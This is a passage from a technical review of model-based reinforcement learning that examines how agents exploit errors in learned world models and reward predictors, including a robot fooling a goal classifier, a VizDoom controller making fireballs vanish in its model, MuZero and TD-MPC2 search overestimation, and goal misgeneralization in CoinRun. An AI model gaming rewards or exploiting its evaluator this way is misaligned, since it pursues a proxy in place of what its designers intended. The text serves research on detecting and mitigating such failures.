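One of the three entries with learned dynamics fits this reasoning. A model-based algorithm received a reward for the forward speed of a simulated running robot, and it made the robot spin until the physics simulator produced an overflow error. The environment actually gave that reward, so the fault lay in the reward and the simulator. The other two entries are the 2018 experiment and a general warning that planners tend to pick plans that run through the worst-modeled parts of the environment.

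In five other entries, a trained network produced the reward, and the agent exploited the network's errors. In the entry most similar to a joint-embedding planner, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish images of the goal from other images, and used its output as the reward. The robot found a peculiar arm movement that made the classifier output 1.0, meaning certain success, while the object was still off the marker. The classifier's training data had no failures of this kind, and a joint-embedding planner's encoder isn't trained on examples of failure either.

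DreamerV3's reward predictor is in a better position because real rewards keep correcting it, whereas the robot's only reward was the classifier's output.

The absence of Dreamer and MuZero from these lists is only weak evidence that they do not game rewards. Both have played dozens of Atari games, and the list includes several Atari exploits by other agents. In Elevator Action, for example, an agent stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the first enemy for small rewards. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such loopholes do not matter when researchers use Atari to compare algorithms, because the aim is a high score. If DreamerV3 exploited a game this way, its published results would show only a good score. Model exploitation is also easy to miss, because an agent that pursues an imaginary reward does badly in the real environment. This looks like an ordinary failure, which Krakovna's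 criterion excludes.

### A MuZero agent rewarded for video quality

MuZero's work on video compression is a useful test because its reward is a proxy for how good a video looks, which is harder to measure. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) used MuZero to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video, aiming for the best possible quality without exceeding a target bitrate. They measured quality by PSNR, a score that falls as the squared differences between the original and compressed pixels grow.

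The reward compares the agent's latest attempt with its own past performance. For each combination of video and target bitrate, the system keeps a running average of the agent's PSNR and of its overshoot, the amount by which it exceeded the target. If the agent has been overshooting, it gains a point for overshooting less and loses one for overshooting more. If both its past average and its latest attempt are within the target, it gains a point if PSNR rose and loses one if PSNR fell.

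This reward was incomplete because an agent already within the target gained nothing by using fewer bits, even when the extra bits no longer improved the picture. The agent did nothing perverse as a result. In a second version, Mandhane and colleagues replaced PSNR with PSNR minus 0.005 times the overshoot, which rewarded the agent for unused bits. The average saving in bits over VP9's standard controller, at equal PSNR, rose from 4.72% to 6.28%.

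The savings were smaller when Mandhane and colleagues measured quality with VMAF, a metric meant to reflect how people perceive video. The first version saved 0.53% and the second 1.88%. An agent that optimizes a proxy will often improve the proxy more than the real target, and here the gap was more than threefold. But both measures improved, so this is not specification gaming. In one video, the agent lowered the quality of the first 60 frames to improve the later, more complex ones. Mandhane and colleagues present this as good planning, which it is if viewers care equally about every frame.

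The agent used 200 search simulations per decision in training, but none in the final tests. Search would have been too slow for practical use, so the agent took the action its policy network gave the highest probability. These results are therefore evidence about the reward and the trained policy, but they don't show how search with a learned model behaves when the agent makes a decision.

### Precautions in Minecraft

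In Minecraft, DreamerV3 received sparse rewards for obtaining items in a sequence of 12 that leads to a diamond. Hafner and colleagues report that every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps. This reward offers few loopholes, because an agent that has obtained an item has done most of what the designer wanted. The only reward-related fault they describe is the large false predictions at the start of training, mentioned above.

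Dreamer 4 faces a harder problem because it trains only on recordings, and its reward predictor learns from events marked in them. Hafner and colleagues drew half of the training sequences at random and half from sequences in which the player accomplished one of 20 tasks. The policy learned to imitate only the successful half. As an additional precaution, they trained the dynamics model only on the random half, "to avoid optimistic generations".

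Suppose one in 100 cave searches turns up a diamond, but half of the searches in the training data do. A dynamics model trained on those data would predict diamonds 50 times too often, and the policy would learn to overvalue caves. This would happen even with a perfect reward predictor, because the dynamics model would feed it too many diamonds.

The model's images of the inventory were still sometimes unclear, and items in them could change over time. These errors matter because the rewards depend on items. If a piece of iron turned into a diamond in imagination, the reward predictor could predict a reward for the change.

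Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes in the actual game. The agent that had practiced in imagination succeeded more often, and faster, than the same agent before that practice. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. At least part of the imagined improvement therefore carried over to the game, but comparing success rates in the game does not show how much higher the imagined rates were.

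### The controller that stopped the fireballs

The clearest case of an agent exploiting a learned world model comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), published five years before DreamerV3. The agent was trained for a task in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. In the task, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

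The system had a compressor that reduced each image to 64 numbers, and a recurrent network that predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Both learned from 10,000 games of random play. A controller with 1,088 parameters chose the player's moves. An evolutionary algorithm trained it only in the game that the recurrent network predicted, adjusting its parameters to make it survive as long as possible.

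In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick is possible in the real game. The controller took the recurrent network's hidden state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The evolutionary training selected for movements that steered the hidden state toward a future without fireballs.

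They reduced the problem by making the predicted game more random. Their recurrent network outputs several possible next states with a probability for each, and the program draws one of them. For example, a monster might fire in one state and not in another. A temperature setting, τ, controls the draw. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the network gives a fireball a 10% chance, that chance stays at 10% for τ = 1, rises to about 16% for τ = 1.3, and drops to about one in 3.5 billion for τ = 0.1.

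Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 games of the real VizDoom. The table gives average survival times, with the spread between games after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
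| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | none | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller got a nearly perfect score, so evolution did not select for the ability to dodge. In the real game, the resulting controller did slightly worse than random moves. People often confuse this failure with the fireball trick, but they differ because here the model had left out the danger, so the controller did not need to find an exploit.

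Higher temperatures helped with both failures. They brought the fireballs back, which gave the controller something to learn from, and they made the trick of putting fireballs out unreliable. The trick requires steering the hidden state precisely, and random draws keep pushing that state off course, whereas dodging works in many possible futures. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, also reports that higher temperatures prevented the controller from exploiting the model's flaws.

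At a temperature of 1.30, the added randomness made the predicted game so difficult that the controller learned less, though its results varied less from game to game. The best setting is somewhere near 1.15, but the exact value is uncertain because results varied so widely. According to *world models experiments* (2018), the notes to the released code, that version used a temperature of 1.25, and its agent should survive more than 900 steps on average.

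The controller scored highest in the model at a temperature of 0.1, where it did worst in the real game. Only tests in the real game showed which temperature worked, so a developer without them would have had good reason to choose the wrong one.

### Imagined and real reward in DreamerV3

Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, looked for a similar gap in DreamerV3 on AntMaze, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. With sparse rewards, the robot receives almost nothing until it reaches the goal. Khassanov compared the average reward in DreamerV3's imagined rollouts with the average reward in its stored experience over five training runs.

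| Environment steps | Imagined reward | Reward in stored experience |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 |

The agent's return in tests stayed below 0.05. On a version of the maze with dense rewards, which give the robot feedback all the way along, the difference between imagined and stored reward also stayed below 0.05. A plausible explanation is that under sparse rewards the reward predictor is trained almost entirely on zeros. It learns to output zero for familiar states, but the data don't determine its output for unfamiliar ones, and the actor learns to seek out unfamiliar states where the output happens to be high.

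DreamerV3's continued interaction with the environment should correct such an error, but in Khassanov's runs the gap kept growing. The imagined states may have been impossible to reach. If the dynamics predictor produces latent states that no real observation would produce, the agent can't visit them, so it never receives the real rewards of zero that would correct the reward predictor there. The error would then come partly from the dynamics predictor. Running the reward predictor on latent states from real observations would test this explanation. If it is accurate on those, the error starts with the dynamics predictor.

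The study is only weak evidence. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its headline figure, an imagined reward 50 times the real one, comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The ratio was already 50 at 100,000 steps, rose to about 67, and returned to 50 by the end, while the absolute gap grew fifteenfold. The study also compares imagined reward with stored experience, which includes the agent's clumsy early attempts, so an agent that had truly improved would also imagine more reward than its past average. The low test returns make improvement an unlikely explanation here, but they don't establish how much of the gap it accounts for.

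Khassanov also reports, as an early warning sign, that the mismatch between predicted and encoded latent states shrank about 50,000 steps before the reward gap appeared, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. But both quantities moved steadily in one direction during training, and any two such trends will correlate strongly. The presentation is also careless in places. One key finding is headed "Hierarchy Amplifies", although the hierarchical agent's gap was about 3.7 times smaller. The 14-fold reduction in the gap from the proposed remedies is a model's prediction that Khassanov had not yet tested.

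Stronger measurements of imagined against real return are scarce. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports one, with the opposite result. On Acrobot Swingup, where a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upright, predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs. The task has dense rewards, so the result fits Khassanov's comparison. Dream-MPC is also closer in design to the joint-embedding family than DreamerV3 is, because it builds on the TD-MPC2 line of agents, which learn to predict embeddings without reconstructing images but also train a reward predictor and a value function. The result still comes from a single task, and one on which it is easy to keep a reward predictor accurate.

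*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) has far more data, but it measures errors in predicted video, not in return. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on the design of Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks. Its predictions could look realistic but differ from what the simulator would do, mostly in situations that were rare in the training data. In Pong, for example, a ball that should have scored could jump back into play. An agent trained inside that model could learn that there is no penalty for letting the ball past.

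### Penalties for doubtful predictions

If a reward predictor is unreliable in unfamiliar states, a natural remedy is to lower its predictions there. This requires some measure of doubt. Khassanov proposes to train five reward predictors separately and subtract a penalty where they disagree:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × (standard deviation of the five predictions),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that in a familiar state the five predictions are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. Their average is 1.0 and their standard deviation about 0.06, so with λ = 1 the adjusted reward is 0.94. In an unfamiliar state they might be 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6. The average there is 2, which looks twice as attractive, but the standard deviation is about 2.3 and the adjusted reward falls to −0.3. The actor now prefers the familiar state.

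The penalty fails if all five predictors make the same mistake, which is a real possibility because they learn from the same data and read the same latent states. If the encoder maps an empty corridor and the goal to nearly the same latent state, all five will predict a reward in the corridor and the penalty will be close to zero.

*HaWMPO* (2026) trains robot policies inside a world model and uses a separate network to estimate how far a predicted sequence departs from reality. It multiplies the reward by (1 − αH), where H is the average of that estimate over a short run of actions and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.5 and H = 0.8, the reward for an apparent success falls from 1 to 0.6. *HaWMPO* reports that this significantly reduces the harm from badly hallucinated training sequences. However, the added network is also trained and can be wrong. The multiplication also works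 only if rewards are positive, because shrinking a negative reward makes a doubtful sequence look better.

Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human behavior serves the same purpose without estimating the model's uncertainty. It relies on the assumption that the model is reliable in situations people have played through, and it penalizes the policy for leaving those situations even when the model's predictions would have been right.

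Other researchers reward uncertainty instead of penalizing it. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) gives the agent a bonus where several reward predictions disagree, to send it to unfamiliar places. Hansen and Wang use signs of model error in a similar way. For one of these, they decode a predicted latent state into an image and encode that image again. If the result differs much from the original prediction, the prediction probably corresponds to no realistic scene. They run the action sequences with the highest error scores in the real simulator and train the model on the results. With as few as 50 such trajectories, they adapted their model to environments it had not been trained on.

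Whether to give an agent a penalty or a bonus for visiting doubtful states depends on whether it can test them safely. An agent in a simulator can visit such a state and learn that the reward is lower than predicted. An agent that learns from fixed recordings cannot visit it, and a robot arm beside a person should not take the risk. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature experiment remains the best evidence that discouraging reliance on the model's details can narrow the gap between scores in the model and in the real game, because they measured both.

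### Which causes a fixed cost removes

The recorded failures can be compared with LeWorldModel by asking whether it has the part that went wrong.

| Failure | Part at fault | Is that part in LeWorldModel? |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Runners boat circles for points | stated reward | no reward, but a goal image and distance rule can also misstate the task |
| Arm movement fools the goal classifier | trained reward network | no classifier, but a trained encoder that judges similarity to the goal |
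| DreamerV3 predicts large rewards early in training | reward predictor and critic | no |
| DreamerV3 imagines reward in AntMaze | reward predictor, perhaps also dynamics | no reward predictor, but learned dynamics |
| VizDoom monsters stop firing | dynamics | yes |

A joint-embedding planner with a fixed cost function has no reward predictor or value function, so it avoids errors from both. The fixed cost function also limits how much the planner can overestimate a plan. In AntMaze, DreamerV3's imagined reward could keep rising while the real reward stayed near zero. A squared distance can't fall below zero, so the joint-embedding planner can predict nothing better than an exact match with the goal. That prediction may still be wrong, and no other plan could then score better.

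Errors in the dynamics remain, and VizDoom is the most relevant case because Ha and Schmidhuber wrote its scoring rule by hand. The rule gave one point for every step survived, so the system had no reward predictor. It did learn to predict the player's death, but the fireball trick didn't depend on an error in that prediction, since a player whom no fireball hits should survive. The model wrongly predicted that the fireballs would vanish, and the scoring rule, though correct, then gave full points for surviving in a future that couldn't happen.

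LeWorldModel also cannot use the remedy that worked in VizDoom, raising the temperature, because its predictor outputs a single next embedding. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that an imperfect deterministic model is easy to exploit. A developer could train several predictors and add their disagreement to the planning cost. A discount like the one in *HaWMPO* would instead shrink the cost of doubtful plans, making the planner more likely to choose them.

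LeWorldModel's search has less opportunity to find such errors than the VizDoom controller did. That controller evolved over many simulated games of up to 2,100 steps each and could read the model's hidden state at every step. A Push-T search tries at most 9,000 plans of 25 actions before the planner gets a new observation of the real scene.

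## Experiments on search with MuZero's learned model

The VizDoom controller found its fireball trick over many games inside the model. MuZero searches with its learned model before every move, so researchers can test directly how model errors affect the search. They can run more simulations, remove the policy prior or replace the learned model with the real simulator, and see how the agent's play changes.

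### Larger errors on unlikely actions

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward that a sequence of actions earns in the game with the reward that the model predicts for it. For a sequence of h actions, the value error is

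|(r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1)) − (u_0 + γ u_1 + … + γ^(h−1) u_(h−1))|,

where r_k is the real reward at step k, u_k is the predicted reward and γ is the discount.

The model's error in predicting the results of the agent's own behavior policy (the full agent, including its search) was close to zero over a few steps and grew with the number of steps. He et al. also listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the behavior policy was to take them. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This trend seemed to become stronger with training, possibly because the agents' behavior became more predictable, which would also make their data less varied.

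He et al. also tested models saved at one stage of training on the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the agent's later, better policies. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps and the policies may not have had time to earn different rewards.

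### How the policy prior restrains the search

To test how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, which treats all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that a bad value function could not cause a failure. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far worse than the same search in the true simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

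With the policy prior restored, searching the learned model beat acting on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than searching the true simulator did. In Breakout, searching the learned model never beat the prior.

MuZero's selection rule, given earlier, explains how the prior helps. Suppose a node has two actions, a familiar one with a prior of 0.98 and an unfamiliar one with a prior of 0.02. The search has already tried the familiar action and found a value of 0.6. MuZero counts the value of an untried action as 0, so the unfamiliar action's score depends entirely on its prior, and the search will pass through the node roughly 640 times before trying it. With a uniform prior of 0.5 for each action, the search tries it within four simulations. If the model badly overrates the unfamiliar action, the search with the uniform prior will keep returning to it, while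 a search of 50 simulations with the policy prior will never reach it.

The policy prior steers the search toward accurate predictions because MuZero trains it to match the distribution of visits in past searches. Those visits also determined the agent's actions and therefore the model's training data, so actions with a high prior are mostly ones the model has seen. He and colleagues confirmed that, after 2,000 training steps in Cart Pole, the sequences MuZero simulated under the policy prior had smaller value errors than those it simulated under the uniform prior.

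A prior would help even with a perfect model, because it keeps the search from wasting simulations on bad moves, but that advantage should shrink as the number of simulations grows. The advantage shrank quickly in the true simulator but persisted in the learned model, which suggests that the prior was also keeping the search away from the model's errors. Breakout is weaker evidence, since the prior's advantage there was no larger in the learned model than in the true simulator.

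The unguided search was also an unusually hard test of the model. In Lunar Lander it ran the model for up to 128 steps, although training had unrolled it for only 10, and much of the sequence consisted of random actions. An ordinary MuZero agent would stop much earlier and use its value network to estimate the remaining return.

### Search trees with impossible positions

For *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei and colleagues trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a board game won by placing five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder that turns hidden states back into images. The decoder had little overall effect on how well the agents played.

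In the board games, the decoded positions stayed recognizable for many steps and became blurry by about step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished sooner, and the predictions drifted badly beyond five steps, the number MuZero unrolls in training. An object missing from the decoded image may still be represented in the hidden state. The Breakout decoder failed to draw the ball even from the hidden state of a real screen, yet the agent still played well.

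In one Gomoku search, the tree contained moves onto occupied points and moves made after the game had ended. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the predicted value still favored Black. If the value had switched to White, the search could have exploited the model's error, as happened in VizDoom. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end of the game, so MuZero's training had made these impossible continuations harmless over that range. They were more common near the end of a game and in larger trees.

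Guei and colleagues propose that MuZero tolerates errors because its search averages many value estimates. If four estimates are off by +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, the errors cancel in the average. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 successive predicted states reduced the error substantially compared with using one state. In Pong it made no difference, apparently because the errors all had the same sign, and four errors of +0.3 still average +0.3. The search can also create such a bias, because it visits a branch more often when the model's value estimate for it is too high.

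Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations per move. Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with more search. Pong agents played equally well at every setting, since the game is easy to master. Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse after several thousand simulations, which they tentatively attribute to accumulated value errors. The policy prior also restrains a large search less, as the example with 640 simulations shows, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations. All the agents had trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so the largest searches were far outside normal use.

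### How little search adds after training

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied where MuZero benefits from its search. They ran versions of the agent on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The scores below are medians, scaled so that a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

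| Where the agent uses its full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead in training only) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

By the end of training, the policy network had therefore learned most of what search provided. Trained agents scored only 7.4 percentage points higher with search than without it, although search was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, the two-jointed pendulum task. When the search budget was raised to 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator added only about 2 points.

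Given these figures, MuZero's good results are weak evidence that its model can support planning by itself. A joint-embedding planner has no trained policy to fall back on, so a model error that barely affects MuZero's score could cause the planner to fail.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and expands every action at one level before going deeper. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the true simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five moves once, yet picking the move with the highest value was much worse than following the policy prior. Since the simulator was correct, the value function had to be at fault. It apparently made large errors about moves that the agent rarely took.

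### Inflated values in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 lies between MuZero and the joint-embedding planners, because it predicts embeddings but also learns a reward predictor R, a policy π and a value function Q. Q estimates the future reward after taking a given action in a given state. TD-MPC2 plans by sampling continuous actions, and it scores a plan of H steps by

R(z_0, a_0) + γ R(z_1, a_1) + … + γ^(H−1) R(z_(H−1), a_(H−1)) + γ^H Q(z_H, π(z_H)),

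where z_h is the predicted embedding and a_h the action at step h. H is usually 3. The search resembles CEM, except that better plans count for more when it computes the next distribution. According to *Valdi* (2026), the policy supplies only a small percentage of the candidate plans. This restrains the search less than MuZero's prior, which affects the choice at every branch.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a one-legged hopper with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, they were 746% too high in a sliding task and 2,159% in a running task.

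They attribute the errors to a mismatch between two policies. The search chooses the actions that enter the training data, but the value function estimates what would happen if the policy network chose them. Search can therefore hide a value error by avoiding the affected state most of the time. In their example, the value function overrates one of two end states in a small graph. From one starting point, the planner finds a better route and never visits the overrated state, so the error remains. From another starting point, the same error sends it to the wrong end state. A plain greedy policy would have gone to the overrated state at once, and the visit would have corrected the estimate.

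To reduce the overestimation, Lin and colleagues penalized the policy for departing from the planner's past actions. The overestimation fell considerably, and average performance on 14 humanoid tasks more than doubled. A version whose policy only imitated the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tested it, which suggests that staying close to the data mattered more than the exact form of the penalty. The original agent also made exaggerated movements, while the constrained one moved cautiously. Exaggerated movements would be expected if the search favored actions with overestimated values, but they don't establish that it did.

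*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled test. It added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q, an agent that learns a similar model but normally acts without searching it. The two agents' models were about equally accurate, yet search helped TD-MPC2 in most tasks and hurt MR.Q in every task but one. Search also made MR.Q overestimate the returns it would get while searching in nearly every task. On one group of simulated robots, search lowered MR.Q's normalized score from 1.46 to 0.67. Using the lowest of ten value estimates, along with a few smaller changes, raised the score with search to 1.54.

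Value functions can also underestimate returns. *Dream-MPC* reports that TD-MPC2's value function, when trained without search, greatly underestimated the returns of a stronger agent on a running task. Training with search reduced the errors, probably because the search had explored more good actions. Search can therefore improve a value function by making its training data more varied, but it can also leave errors uncorrected by avoiding the states that would reveal them.

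Other recent designs also score plans more cautiously. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lowers the value at the end of a plan if several value functions give different estimates of it, and *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) averages return predictions over several dynamics models.

### Planning failure or specification gaming

None of these results is specification gaming, because each is a case of poor performance on the objective as written. Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got lower game scores with more search, and unguided search, breadth-first search and MR.Q also did badly.

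It is harder to tell whether the search in these cases exploited the model or just received bad information from it. He et al. report only the size of the value errors, and *Demystifying MuZero Planning* reports squared errors, so neither shows whether the estimates were too high or too low. The search exploits the model only when it picks bad moves because the model's value estimates for unfamiliar actions are too high. If those estimates are too low, the search misses good moves instead.

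A search can also fail when its model has no errors. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine make reward impossible. Even with a perfect model and value function, a search that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding a good three-step plan, but about a 1 in 10 million chance of finding a good ten-step plan.

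Replacing the learned model with the true simulator separates some of these causes. Model exploitation should disappear, because the simulator has no model error. Specification gaming should persist or get worse, because the agent can now pursue the wrong objective more accurately. A search that runs out of candidates will still fail. By this test, the Cart Pole failure came mainly from the learned model, because the same unguided search did much better in the true simulator. The breadth-first search failure came from the value function.

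To detect exploitation, researchers must also compare the plans that the search selects with other plans. They can execute both from the same saved state and measure how much the model overestimated each one. Some overestimation of the selected plans is normal even if the model's errors are random, because a search tends to select overrated plans. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. For N equally good plans with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the selected plan is overestimated by about σ√(2 log N). With 9,000 plans, that is 4.3σ.

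*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted and real outcomes for a joint-embedding planner that improves its plans by gradient descent. In one test, plans from three sources were executed from 300 saved states in AntMaze. For optimized plans, the real squared distance to the goal embedding was on average 17.4 higher than predicted, compared with 1.9 for recorded actions and 1.2 for proposals from a generator trained on recorded trajectories. In a separate test over 90 optimization steps, the real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and ended at 23.4, while the gap between real and predicted distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The planner was exploiting errors in its model while its objective stayed fixed. MuZero's published experiments contain no measurement of this that is as direct.

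### Searching without a policy prior

The table compares the three designs on the features that affect how MuZero's results carry over. The LeWorldModel column gives the settings Maes and colleagues used.

| Feature | MuZero | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of candidate actions | every branch weighted by a policy prior | random plans and a few from a policy | Gaussian, refitted to the best plans |
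| Typical depth | about 15 moves on average with 400 simulations in Go and Gomoku | 3 steps | 5 steps of 5 actions each |
| Score at the end of a plan | learned value | learned value | distance to goal embedding |
| Actions before replanning | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Search results become training data | yes | yes | no |

The warning from MuZero applies more strongly to CEM because CEM has no prior over actions. It draws its first plans from a Gaussian centred on zero, regardless of the current image or what people or scripts did in the recordings. Later rounds move toward whatever plans the predictor scores well, and nothing keeps them close to familiar actions. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that random commands to a four-legged robot's eight joints produce a twitch, whereas the training data show coordinated walking.

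They changed the space the planner searches so that a random draw from the same Gaussian decodes into actions resembling those recorded in similar states. Across three joint-embedding models, including LeWorldModel, the average success rate for goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. The gain disappeared when they removed the training term that matches the encoded actions to the planner's Gaussian. This result, from a system with no reward or value function, supports the explanation He and colleagues gave for MuZero's prior.

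*PRISM* (2026) reports a similar gain from a learned action prior that sets both the centre and the spread of the planner's samples. Success rates rose by 11.8 to 35.4 percentage points in all twelve combinations of task and search budget. With the prior, the planner also did better using 32 candidates per round than the ordinary planner did using 128. Needing fewer candidates would be useful even with a perfect predictor, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from avoiding model errors.

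The warning is weaker for short plans, as the safe horizon derived earlier implies, and LeWorldModel adds no learned value at the end of its plans. Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan, but it doesn't distinguish joint-embedding planners from MuZero, which replans after every action.

The accuracy of the predictor may matter more than any of these features. Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution and checked whether a planner's cost function scored that solution better than the plans CEM had found. On Push-T with DINO-WM, it did in 17 of 20 failures, so CEM had missed a better-scoring plan. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it did in none of 67 failures, so the model scored CEM's plans at least as well as the real solution.

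Quadrupling the search helped on Push-T, where CEM had been missing good plans, and raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43 out of 112. A related model, JEPA-WM, improved there from 27 to 34, but that change is small enough to be chance. MuZero showed a similar contrast between Go and Breakout. Jia and colleagues then kept Push-T and the planner unchanged but stored the predictor's weights with less precision. With 4-bit weights, the share of failures in which the model scored a CEM plan at least as well as the known solution rose from 22% to 91%, so the search was now mostly failing by choosing overrated plans rather than by missing good ones.

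One objection to comparing MuZero with a joint-embedding predictor is that MuZero's model has a narrower training target than the predictor, which must predict the whole embedding. He et al. suggest that such richer training might generalize better when data are scarce. But when Hamrick et al. also trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations, the model became only slightly more accurate and the overall pattern of results stayed the same. Liu et al. measured the large gap for optimized plans in a model that predicts whole embeddings, so richer training alone does not remove the problem.

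## Tests of goal misgeneralization, with and without a learned reward

MuZero's search failures were easy to notice because the agents played badly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal competently pursues something other than the task. Researchers detect this by changing the environment so that the intended goal requires different behavior from other goals that would have earned the same reward in training. Most of these tests have used agents without a world model. For joint-embedding planners, the nearest equivalent is a benchmark from October 2026 that gives trained planners new goals in familiar environments.

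### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game from the Procgen benchmark with automatically generated levels. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching it earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned reward. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

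The agents still navigated the levels skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Although the reward was correct throughout, it could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" because the two always coincided in training.

Because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it a little less often than this baseline, so the coin influenced them somewhat. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels cut the failure rate to roughly a third, and more randomization reduced it further.

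Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose that α is the share of training levels on which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward, that each level's return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average return. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun 2% of such levels was enough to make goal misgeneralization much rarer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels chosen to maximize the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, so that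 an agent that ignores the true goal keeps encountering levels where it does badly. In grid worlds this reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it.

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that holds several hypotheses about what the reward is for. The agent solved the moved-coin test without any new reward information.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the intended goal during training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed one key for each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

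Goals from earlier training can survive later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained model-free agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. They tested each of 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

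They fitted one score per object to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even in situations training had never covered. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that moves from red crosses to black crosses may go on looking for crosses and barely learn to value black.

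### Lost skills and wrong goals

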